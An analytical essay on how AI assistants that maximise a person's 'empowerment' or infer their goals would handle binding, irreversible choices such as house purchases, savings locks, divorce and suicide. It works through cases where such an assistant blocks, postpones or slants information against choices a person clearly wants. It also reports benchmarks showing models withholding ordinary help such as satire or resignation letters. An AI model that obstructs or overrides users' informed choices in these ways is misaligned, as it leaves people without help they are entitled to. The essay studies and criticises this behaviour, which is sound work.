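Du and colleagues point out that the assistant would easily have succeeded in the failed trials if it had switched to empowerment. In those trials a block covered the real goal, and an assistant trying to increase the person's options would have moved the block. They left combining goal inference with empowerment to future work. Their results support empowerment as a fallback when inference fails, but the house buyer's problem is different. The simulated person gave up no options by reaching the goal, so the empowering assistant had no reason to prevent it.

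### Adding empowerment to a reward

The simplest combination, which Du and colleagues used for the lunar lander, adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight c, to an ordinary reward. With this formula, the assistant may resist a person's choice even when it knows exactly what they want.

Suppose the assistant is certain that the person wants the house and gets a reward of 1 if they buy it. Buying leaves the person with 1 bit of empowerment, and blocking the purchase leaves them with 2.81. The assistant therefore helps only if 1 is greater than 1.81c, that is, if c is below about 0.55. If the reward comes once but the assistant counts empowerment in each of the next ten years, c must be below about 0.055. Above that value, the assistant blocks a purchase it knows the person wants, just as the lander's copilot hovered when c was too high.

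A designer could set c low enough to prevent this, but the limit differs between decisions. If a purchase matters half as much to the person and causes the same loss of options, c must be half as large. The designer would have to know how much each choice matters to the person, as well as which one they want.

### Switching when the person means to commit

Zhao suggested an assistant that would normally empower the person but switch to goal inference when a higher-level module detected that the person intended to commit to something. Zhao doubted that this would work, partly because goal inference brings back familiar problems of making AI serve people's interests.

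The switch also gives the assistant, in its normal mode, a reason to prevent the person from ever seeming committed. The person has 3 bits of empowerment while they are undecided about the house, but they will have 1 bit if the switch leads to the purchase. The assistant could therefore hide new listings or keep suggesting that they rent. A designer could make the assistant plan as if the switch didn't exist, but it would still have a reason to discourage the purchase while the person was deciding.

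Detecting a commitment is also harder than detecting the failure in the grid experiment, where the person stopped moving. Someone who has thought about a house for years may send the estate agent the same message as someone who fell in love with it an hour ago.

Some recent systems adjust gradually instead of switching. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a robot that shares control with a person. It updates the probability of each possible goal after every human command, then combines the person's command with its own:

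final command = (1 − β) · person's command + β · robot's command

The share β depends on how confident the robot is about the goal. The robot's own command averages the movements that suit each goal, weighted by the goals' probabilities. Averaging is reasonable for steering a robot arm, because the person can correct the movement a moment later. It doesn't work for binding choices, because there is no useful average of buying a house and going back to university.

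### Learned values for the short term

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell suggests that the AI learn what people value in the short term and use empowerment for the long term. Cannell expects short-term values to be much easier to model.

The division works well for the expensive meal eaten alone. The pleasure comes the same evening, when the learned values apply, and the price has little effect on the person's options ten years later.

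Using learned values for the near term and empowerment for the long term works badly for a marriage. Suppose being married benefits someone by 1 unit a year for 40 years and reduces their empowerment by 1 bit in each of those years. If the AI switches from learned values to empowerment after five years, it counts five years of benefit against 35 years of lost options. It would support the marriage only if it gave each bit of empowerment less than a seventh of the weight of each unit of benefit. Moving the cut-off to 40 years would correct this, but the AI would then need the model of long-term values that the division was meant to avoid.

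In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes objected more broadly that the values Cannell expects to drift most also determine what kind of future people end up with, and that people care a great deal about how those values drift.

Cannell also says corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction, may be useful in a mixed design, though it would be unnecessary if empowerment were enough. An AI that acts on learned values may have learned the wrong ones, so people would need to be able to overrule it.

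### Weighting each goal by its probability

Heitzig and Potham suggest a way of combining empowerment with goal inference in which certainty about the goal always outweighs the lost options. Their measure, individual power, adds up a person's capability to attain each goal on a list. They propose replacing this sum with an average weighted by the probability that the person has each goal, and updating the probabilities as evidence comes in. They mention this only briefly, as a middle ground between their approach and assistance games, and don't analyse it.

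The house example shows how it would work. Let p be the probability that the person wants to buy the house, and divide the remaining probability equally among the seven other goals. One of these, earning rent, is still attainable after the purchase. If every attainable goal is certain to succeed, the weighted average is simply the probability that the person can still get what they want:

after helping: p + (1 − p)/7

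after blocking: 1 − p

Helping scores higher when p is above 6/13, or about 46%.

| Probability that the person wants the house | Score if the assistant helps | Score if it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (all eight goals equally likely) | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 46% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.10 |

This also stops a longer list of goals from making each one count for less, because the assistant no longer gives weight to hundreds of things that the person almost certainly doesn't want. With 1,000 goals, of which the house and one other are still achievable after the purchase, the threshold is still just under 50%.

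However, a threshold of 46% is low for a choice that nobody can undo. If p is 50%, the assistant would help, even though there is a 43% chance that the purchase rules out what the person really wants. The formula also doesn't require the person to have asked for anything, so an assistant with access to their bank account could buy the house on a guess, and a wrong guess would cost them their savings.

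### If the assistant can postpone the purchase

Waiting is safer than helping or blocking because it keeps all eight goals attainable. If delay carries no penalty, waiting scores 1, and buying the house can match that only when p is 100%. An assistant that can wait would therefore do so whenever it had any doubt.

Heitzig and Potham's measure does penalise delay, because it discounts goals that take longer to reach. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year and their preferred exponent of 2, waiting a year scores 0.95², or about 0.90, so buying now scores higher only when p is above about 89%. If the assistant can postpone the purchase by one month at a time, each month lowers the score so little that buying now scores higher only when p is above 99%.

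These figures assume that the assistant will buy the house when the wait is over. If it always postpones again, the house is not attainable, so waiting is no better than blocking. The measure can take this into account, because it depends on how the assistant will behave. The next table shows the longest delay that scores higher than buying now, if the assistant buys the house after that delay.

| Probability that the person wants the house | Longest delay that scores higher than buying now |
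|---|---|
| 50% | About 5.5 years |
| 60% | About 4.1 years |
| 80% | About 1.8 years |
| 90% | About 10 months |

An assistant that correctly predicts its own behaviour will therefore not postpone forever. But an assistant could do so if it wrongly expects each delay to be the last, like a person who plans every Friday to do the accounts on Saturday and never does them.

Adding goal inference makes the conflict much smaller than it was with pure empowerment, because the assistant stops resisting once it is confident enough about the person's goal. The outcome depends on whether it can become that confident and whether it has inferred the right goal.

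### What behaviour does not reveal

People with different goals often behave the same way for years. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an observer can't distinguish between goals that lead to identical behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, watching someone reveals at most 1 bit about which goal they have.

Goal inference is difficult to combine with Cannell's convergence argument. The future house buyer and the future boat buyer save in the same way, so the assistant learns nothing from their saving about which of them wants a house. If all eight goals in the example begin with ten years of saving, p is still 12.5% when the time comes to buy.

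Behaviour can also be misleading. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

One model estimates people's preferences, beliefs and biases together. It allows for an agent that gives too much weight to immediate rewards and may or may not foresee this. In one example, an agent walks to lunch three times. It ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, after taking a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. Under a model without temptation, the agent appears to prefer doughnuts, and the café visit is treated as a random error. The model with temptation gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, since avoiding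 the shop makes sense for someone who expects to give in.

When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The model's inference is therefore similar to people's, but both figures are close to even odds. In the house example, a probability of 59% would be enough for the assistant to choose helping over blocking, but it would postpone if it could.

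Whether the assistant supports the saver's request for a lock until December depends on the choice of model. In the earlier example, the saver could buy any of four small things this week or any of eight larger things in December, and managed to keep the money one time in four. If the assistant weights goals by their probability, it supports the lock when it is more than about 52% sure that the saver wants one of the larger things. If it initially treats all 12 goals as equally likely, this probability starts at 67%, so it supports the lock.

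Then the saver spends the money in the first week. Suppose people who want the small things spend it 90% of the time. In a model without temptation, people who want the larger things might spend it only 10% of the time, so the probability that the saver wants the larger things falls to 18% and the assistant refuses the lock. In a correct model, they spend it 75% of the time, so the probability falls only to about 63% and the assistant still supports the lock. After four weeks of spending, the correct model also gives a probability below half, 49%, and the assistant refuses. The assistant therefore becomes less likely to help with a lock as the saver keeps failing to save.

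### Would more observation help?

Observing someone for longer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people whose discount rate depends on how far away an outcome is, as it does with present bias. They proved that even unlimited observation of such a person's behaviour can leave an observer too uncertain about their preferences to work out what they would choose if they discounted at a constant rate. This holds in nearly every environment they consider, even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts.

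Their example is someone who joins a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, and the later benefit has a value of 30. The person divides each value by 1 plus the number of steps until that outcome. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so they join. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

Now imagine a second person who likes being a member but finds exercise slightly unpleasant and gets nothing from it. Joining is worth +1 and exercising is worth −1, as for the first person, so both join and go home. A commitment to exercise would help the first person, but it would make the second do something unpleasant for no benefit.

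| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Value of joining, as seen before joining | +1 | +1 |
| Value of exercising, as seen at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Total from joining and exercising, without discounting | +13 | 0 |
| Total from joining and going home, without discounting | −1 | +1 |

The assistant could learn more by watching them in other environments. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work on combining evidence from several environments to reduce this kind of uncertainty. That work studied people who discount at a constant rate. Asking would be quicker, since the first person would probably say they wish they exercised more.

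### What is left for empowerment once the person has asked?

A clear request takes seconds and can reveal a goal that years of observation can't. Suppose people ask for what they want 90% of the time and otherwise ask for one of the seven other things at random. If all eight goals were equally likely beforehand, a single request for the house raises p to 90%, just above the 89% needed to justify buying now instead of waiting a year. A second request raises p to 99.8%, which is enough to justify buying now even when the assistant can postpone by a month at a time.

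A request can also correct what the assistant has inferred from behaviour. After four weeks of spending, the assistant gave a 49% probability that the saver wanted the larger purchases. If savers who want them are 20 times as likely to ask for a lock as savers who don't, the request raises the probability to 95%, and the assistant agrees to the lock.

Assistants are also getting better at using what people say. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that assistance systems already use foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) to interpret spoken corrections while a person controls a robot. It contrasts this kind of goal inference with methods that only adjust individual movements, without working out what task the person has in mind.

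If the assistant simply does what people ask, empowerment no longer determines whether they can make a binding choice. Empowerment can still guide the assistant when nobody has asked for anything, as when the robot clears a doorway. The coding assistant from Ellis and colleagues similarly uses it to decide how much to write before leaving the next decision to the programmer.

Empowerment can also help the assistant choose how to carry out a request. Suppose one mortgage lets the buyer sell the house early, which keeps three of the seven other goals attainable, while another keeps only one attainable. When p is 90%, the first mortgage scores 0.94 and the second 0.91, so the assistant recommends the first. When p is 100%, both score 1, because the other goals have zero probability and add nothing to the score. The assistant then ignores the possibility that the buyer will change their mind.

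Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could adjust how quickly the assistant learns and forgets goals. Forgetting would keep some weight on other goals, but it can bring back the original conflict. If the assistant assumes a 10% chance each year that the person's goal is replaced by one drawn at random from all eight, p falls from 90% to below 46% after eight years. From then on, it rates the person's situation as better if they never bought the house. An assistant that gives enough weight to those later years would again have a reason to resist, even though the buyer has made a clear request.

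Using empowerment to choose how to carry out a request can also defeat the purpose of the request. A saver who asks for a locked account wants to be unable to withdraw the money. Among accounts described as locked, the one that makes early withdrawal easiest leaves the most options open, so the assistant would recommend that one. It would avoid this only if it understood that losing the option to withdraw was part of the request.

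## When should an assistant slow down an irreversible choice?

People sometimes resign in anger, sign contracts they have misread or send money to the wrong account, and later wish that something had made them wait. An empowering assistant has a reason to delay these choices, but the same reason applies to a happy couple's wedding. Economists have a narrower account, in which the value of waiting depends on what the person will learn in the meantime.

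### What waiting is worth

Option value is what a person gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed it in 1974 for irreversible decisions, such as building on a natural area. They showed that a planner who compares only average costs and benefits will make such decisions too readily, because the comparison leaves out the chance to learn more first.

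Suppose a house buyer's employer will announce in a month whether the local office is staying open. There is a 60% chance that it will stay open, which would leave the buyer 30 units better off for having bought the house. If the office closes, the buyer will have to move away and sell at a loss of 20 units. Buying today is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20, or 10 units on average. Waiting lets the buyer go ahead only if the office is staying open, which is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18 units on average. The option value of waiting is the difference, 8 units.

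The seller will hold the house for a month for a fee of 3 units. Whether the buyer should pay it depends on how much they will learn in that month.

| What the buyer learns during the month | Value of buying now | Value of waiting, after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the office will stay open | 10 | 15 |
| A forecast that is right 80% of the time | 10 | 9.8 |
| Nothing | 10 | 7 |

Waiting is worth the fee only in the top row. In the bottom row, the option value is zero. It would also be zero if the news couldn't change the decision, for example because the buyer would be glad to own the house even if the office closed.

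Buying the house lowers the person's empowerment whether or not any news is coming, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would prefer to wait in all three rows, even after the month was over.

To calculate option value, an assistant needs some idea of what each outcome is worth to the person. But it can often just ask whether the person expects to learn anything soon that could change their mind. Heitzig and Potham's robot asks for one confirmation before an irreversible step, which is also a way of waiting for information, since a repeated order is less likely to be a mistake.

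### Do cooling-off periods prevent regret?

By waiting, people can also learn whether they still want something once a mood has passed. Many consumer laws give buyers time to do this. Buyers in the United States have three business days to cancel most sales made at their door, and buyers in the European Union have 14 days to cancel most online purchases.

Temporary conditions affect what people buy. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders for cold-weather items and estimated that a 30°F drop in temperature on the day of the order made a return about 4% more likely. The buyers seem to have overestimated how much they would want these items on milder days.

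Few people use their right to cancel, however. Jeff Sovern (2014) surveyed American businesses that have to offer a cooling-off period, and they reported that customers rarely cancelled. Perhaps few customers had regrets, but some may not have known about the right or got round to using it. Allowing more time may not lead more people to cancel. Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling (2016) combined studies of shops' return policies and found that longer deadlines were associated with fewer returns, possibly because people grow attached to what they own.

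A delay before a purchase works differently from one after it, because people who do nothing end up without the item instead of keeping it. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) estimated that waiting periods for handguns reduced gun homicides in the United States by about 17%.

A mandatory waiting period delays everybody, including people who were sure from the start. Camerer and colleagues (2003) argued that such a rule is acceptable if it greatly helps people who are making a mistake and does little harm to everybody else. Suppose 5% of buyers would each avoid a loss of 20 units by waiting, an average gain of 1 unit per buyer. The delay is worthwhile if each of the other buyers loses half a unit by waiting, but it does more harm than good if each loses 2 units.

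There is little direct evidence on whether waiting periods before marriage prevent regret. The closest evidence comes from the blood tests that many American states once required before a wedding. Buckles, Guldi and Price (2011) found that this requirement reduced the number of marriage licences a state issued by about 6%. About half of the drop came from couples who married in another state, and the rest came from couples who didn't marry. A small obstacle can therefore prevent a commitment, but the study doesn't show whether the couples who didn't marry were better off.

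Waiting periods for divorce seem to have larger effects. Jungmin Lee (2013) found that a cooling-off period in South Korea reduced divorces among couples who had both agreed to separate. In China, where a 30-day period began in 2021, the number of divorces registered without a court case fell by about 43% that year. Some couples had hurried to divorce before the rule began, which exaggerates the fall, and the number partly recovered later. Besides delaying divorce, the Chinese rule lets either spouse block it temporarily by withdrawing the application during the 30 days, and the other must then go to court.

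A delay that reduces divorces doesn't necessarily reduce regret. Doherty, Willoughby and Peterson (2011) surveyed 2,484 divorcing parents in Minnesota, and about one in four thought their marriage could still be saved. Both spouses thought so in only about one couple in nine. A delay might help those couples, but it also makes the others wait, including people who are trying to leave a violent spouse.

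### A person who wants to die

An assistant that maximises empowerment would oppose a person's decision to die, whatever their reasons. Zhao called suicide the best example of how empowerment can conflict with what people want. Cannell replied that preventing it is right, and that any AI guided by what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer would also prevent it. Cannell counts this agreement in favour of empowerment.

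Cannell imagines a happy man called Bob who develops a benign brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted others to protect him from this. Once he has it, he would probably accept a treatment that removed his suffering without ending his life. Cannell thinks most suicidal people would accept such a treatment if it were available and they believed it would work.

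There is good evidence that the wish to die often passes. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) reviewed studies of people who had harmed themselves and found that between 0.5% and 2% died by suicide within a year, and somewhat more than 5% after nine years. This risk is far higher than in the general population, but the great majority did not die by suicide. Waiting has a very high option value here, in the sense used in the house example, because the person may soon feel differently and would lose everything by dying.

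Cannell's other arguments are weaker because they would justify overriding almost any unusual decision. One is that an AI should consider all the possible versions of Bob, most of whom want to live, and favour the futures that contain them. Another is that most people don't want others to die by suicide, so this preference would prevail if everyone's wishes were combined. The same reasoning could be used against a woman's decision to become a nun, since most possible versions of her never wanted to take vows, and many people would prefer that their relatives didn't join a convent.

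The main reply to Cannell is that some decisions to die are considered and valid. In 2002 an English court heard the case of Ms B, a paralysed woman who wanted doctors to switch off the ventilator that kept her alive. The judge rejected the argument that she couldn't make an informed decision until she had tried rehabilitation, found that she had the mental capacity to decide, and ruled that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. English law treats her choice as refusing treatment, not suicide, but an empowering assistant would not make that distinction, and it would have the same reason to resist Ms B's settled decision as it would in the case of Bob's tumour.

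Oregon's law on assisted dying gives patients time to reconsider while letting them act on a considered decision. It applies to adults whom doctors expect to die within six months. Two doctors must agree that the patient qualifies, and the patient must normally make two spoken requests at least 15 days apart. About a third of the people prescribed the lethal drugs have not taken them.

### Soft and hard paternalism

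Philosophers describe the difference between Bob and Ms B in terms of two kinds of paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interfering only when a choice may not really be the person's own, because they are misinformed, ill, under pressure or not thinking clearly. Hard paternalism also permits interfering with an informed, voluntary choice, for the person's own good.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. He thought that someone who knows about the danger should usually be free to take the risk. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg added that others may delay someone long enough to find out whether their choice is voluntary, and should require stronger evidence that it is when the harm would be more serious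 or harder to reverse.

Feinberg's scale justifies more caution about a house sale than about a haircut, and far more about a threat to someone's life. But if there is no limit to the evidence required, people can abuse the scale by demanding more until anyone whose choice they dislike fails to provide enough. The argument that Ms B had to try rehabilitation first would have had this effect, because a person always lacks some relevant experience.

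An assistant that maximises empowerment behaves like a hard paternalist, because it still has a reason to resist a purchase or a wedding after the person has shown that the choice is informed and voluntary.

### What AI developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the rules the company wants its models to follow. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe, and made many of the rules easy to override so that models would not be paternalistic. It also told models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

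Self-harm was an exception to this emphasis on autonomy. Under the February 2025 version, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025), models were never to encourage or enable self-harm. They were to tell the user that people could help, and to recommend immediate help if the danger was imminent.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the current version of the Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, as a set of rules based on five values, one of which is human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its guidance on choices that people may regret. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz sums up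 the policy as warning people about foolish choices and then letting them go ahead. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, gives an example that bears directly on binding choices. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate dessert, the model should ask one question and then place the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask a question.

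This rule protects people from forgetting their own request, but it does little against temptation. Asking again works well against random mistakes, but someone whose craving lasts ten minutes will give the same answer twice. The user wanted something like the smoker's timed safe but got only a reminder. That is probably a reasonable compromise for sweets, but it would not be enough for someone who wanted something like a self-binding directive, which is meant to hold even when the person later objects.

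Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also generally favours autonomy when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, though Claude should still weigh their welfare against it.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes rules under which an AI would advise people rather than decide for them. The AI would often ask about a person's situation before giving advice, while trying not to annoy them or push an agenda.

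### How assistants behave in tests

Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 models responded to simulated users. In 500 of the tests, a user asked the model to make an important life decision for them, said they would act on the answer, and gave reasons why the model should decide. Another AI model scored the replies and deducted points from those that took over the decision. The average score was 39.2%, and typical replies expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%.

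The researchers also tested whether models would respect unusual values. For example, a simulated user who cares a great deal about palindromes might have to choose between them and more money. Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25.1%, while Meta's scored 56.2%. So the models most likely to leave a decision to the user were also the most likely to steer the user towards a conventional choice. An assistant can do both by declining to decide and then describing the options in a slanted way. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a ranking to maximise, since people disagree about what supports human agency.

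*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,649 people in the United States. In one scenario, a user with little savings and no other job asks, after a bad day, for a letter of resignation effective immediately. The assistant can write it at once, or first go through the user's savings, health insurance and job prospects, and then write whatever the user decides. The table also covers two other scenarios and counts only answers that stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

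| Choice | People | 23 models | Newest model from each of six families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk through the resignation before writing the letter | 64.1% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Put honesty before autonomy when someone wants to replace chemotherapy with an alternative treatment | 61.8% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Write a satirical sketch as its creator wants it | 74.4% | 30.2% | 21.6% |

Most people approved of a short delay before the resignation, which matches how the models responded. But more than a third wanted the letter straight away, and hardly any model would have given it to them. The satire results show that the models also hold back on choices that most people would leave to the user.

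Mitic and colleagues also found that in five of the six model families, later versions gave less weight to autonomy. The decline was concentrated in scenarios they classified as low-stakes, which they take as evidence that safety training doesn't explain it. But they classified the resignation scenario as low-stakes, and losing an income can be serious for someone with few savings.

Results depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. In 20 scenarios about personal choices, *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that assistants told users which option to take without explaining the trade-off in only 0% to 3% of cases when their stored notes about the user were neutral. They did so more often when the notes suggested that the user liked short answers, and most often when the researchers had planted a preference in the notes. Users in such cases can't easily tell why the assistant has decided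 for them. Results were less favourable in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), where models met only 47.1% of the criteria for giving information in a way that preserves autonomy.

Assistants can also make irreversible choices too easy. *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, describes users who sent personal messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They could not take back a message once a partner had read it, so a pause before sending would have helped them more than a faster draft. The most common severe risk in the study, that of distorting people's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

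### When resistance is justified

The strongest justification for a delay is doubt about what the person wants. An assistant with such a doubt should be able to name a question and an answer that would settle it. It might ask whether the person meant to transfer the whole balance, or whether they have seen the penalty for repaying the mortgage early. If no answer would satisfy the assistant, it disagrees with the choice, and asking more questions only hides the disagreement. A designer can guard against this by limiting in advance how much evidence the assistant may require, with a higher limit for choices that are more serious or harder to reverse.

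A delay should apply only to the step that can't be undone. For example, the assistant can write a resignation letter immediately and suggest sending it in the morning. The user keeps control if they can still tell it to send the letter now. If the wait restarts each time it ends, or if a job offer expires overnight, the assistant has in effect refused.

An assistant can usually give people information and still respect their choice, because they can still do everything they could do before. But it can also obstruct someone with true statements, by repeating a warning until they give up or by mentioning only the drawbacks of buying a house. One useful test is whether the assistant would describe the options the same way to someone leaning towards the other one.

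An assistant should be much more cautious about suicide than about a purchase. The wish to die often passes, the harm is final, and an assistant can't assess somebody's mental capacity from a conversation. These are good reasons for it to refuse to help someone end their life, and to put them in touch with people who can support them. They don't justify obstructing someone like Ms B, who asked doctors and a court to examine her decision. If she had wanted help writing to the court, an assistant should have helped her.

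Requests for a lock need different timing, because waiting can defeat their purpose. A lock that starts on Saturday doesn't help the saver who spends everything by Friday. If they ask a week before payday, the assistant can give them three days to reconsider before setting the lock, so that they can no longer cancel by the time they are paid. If they ask on payday, it should check that they understand the terms, then lock the account at once.
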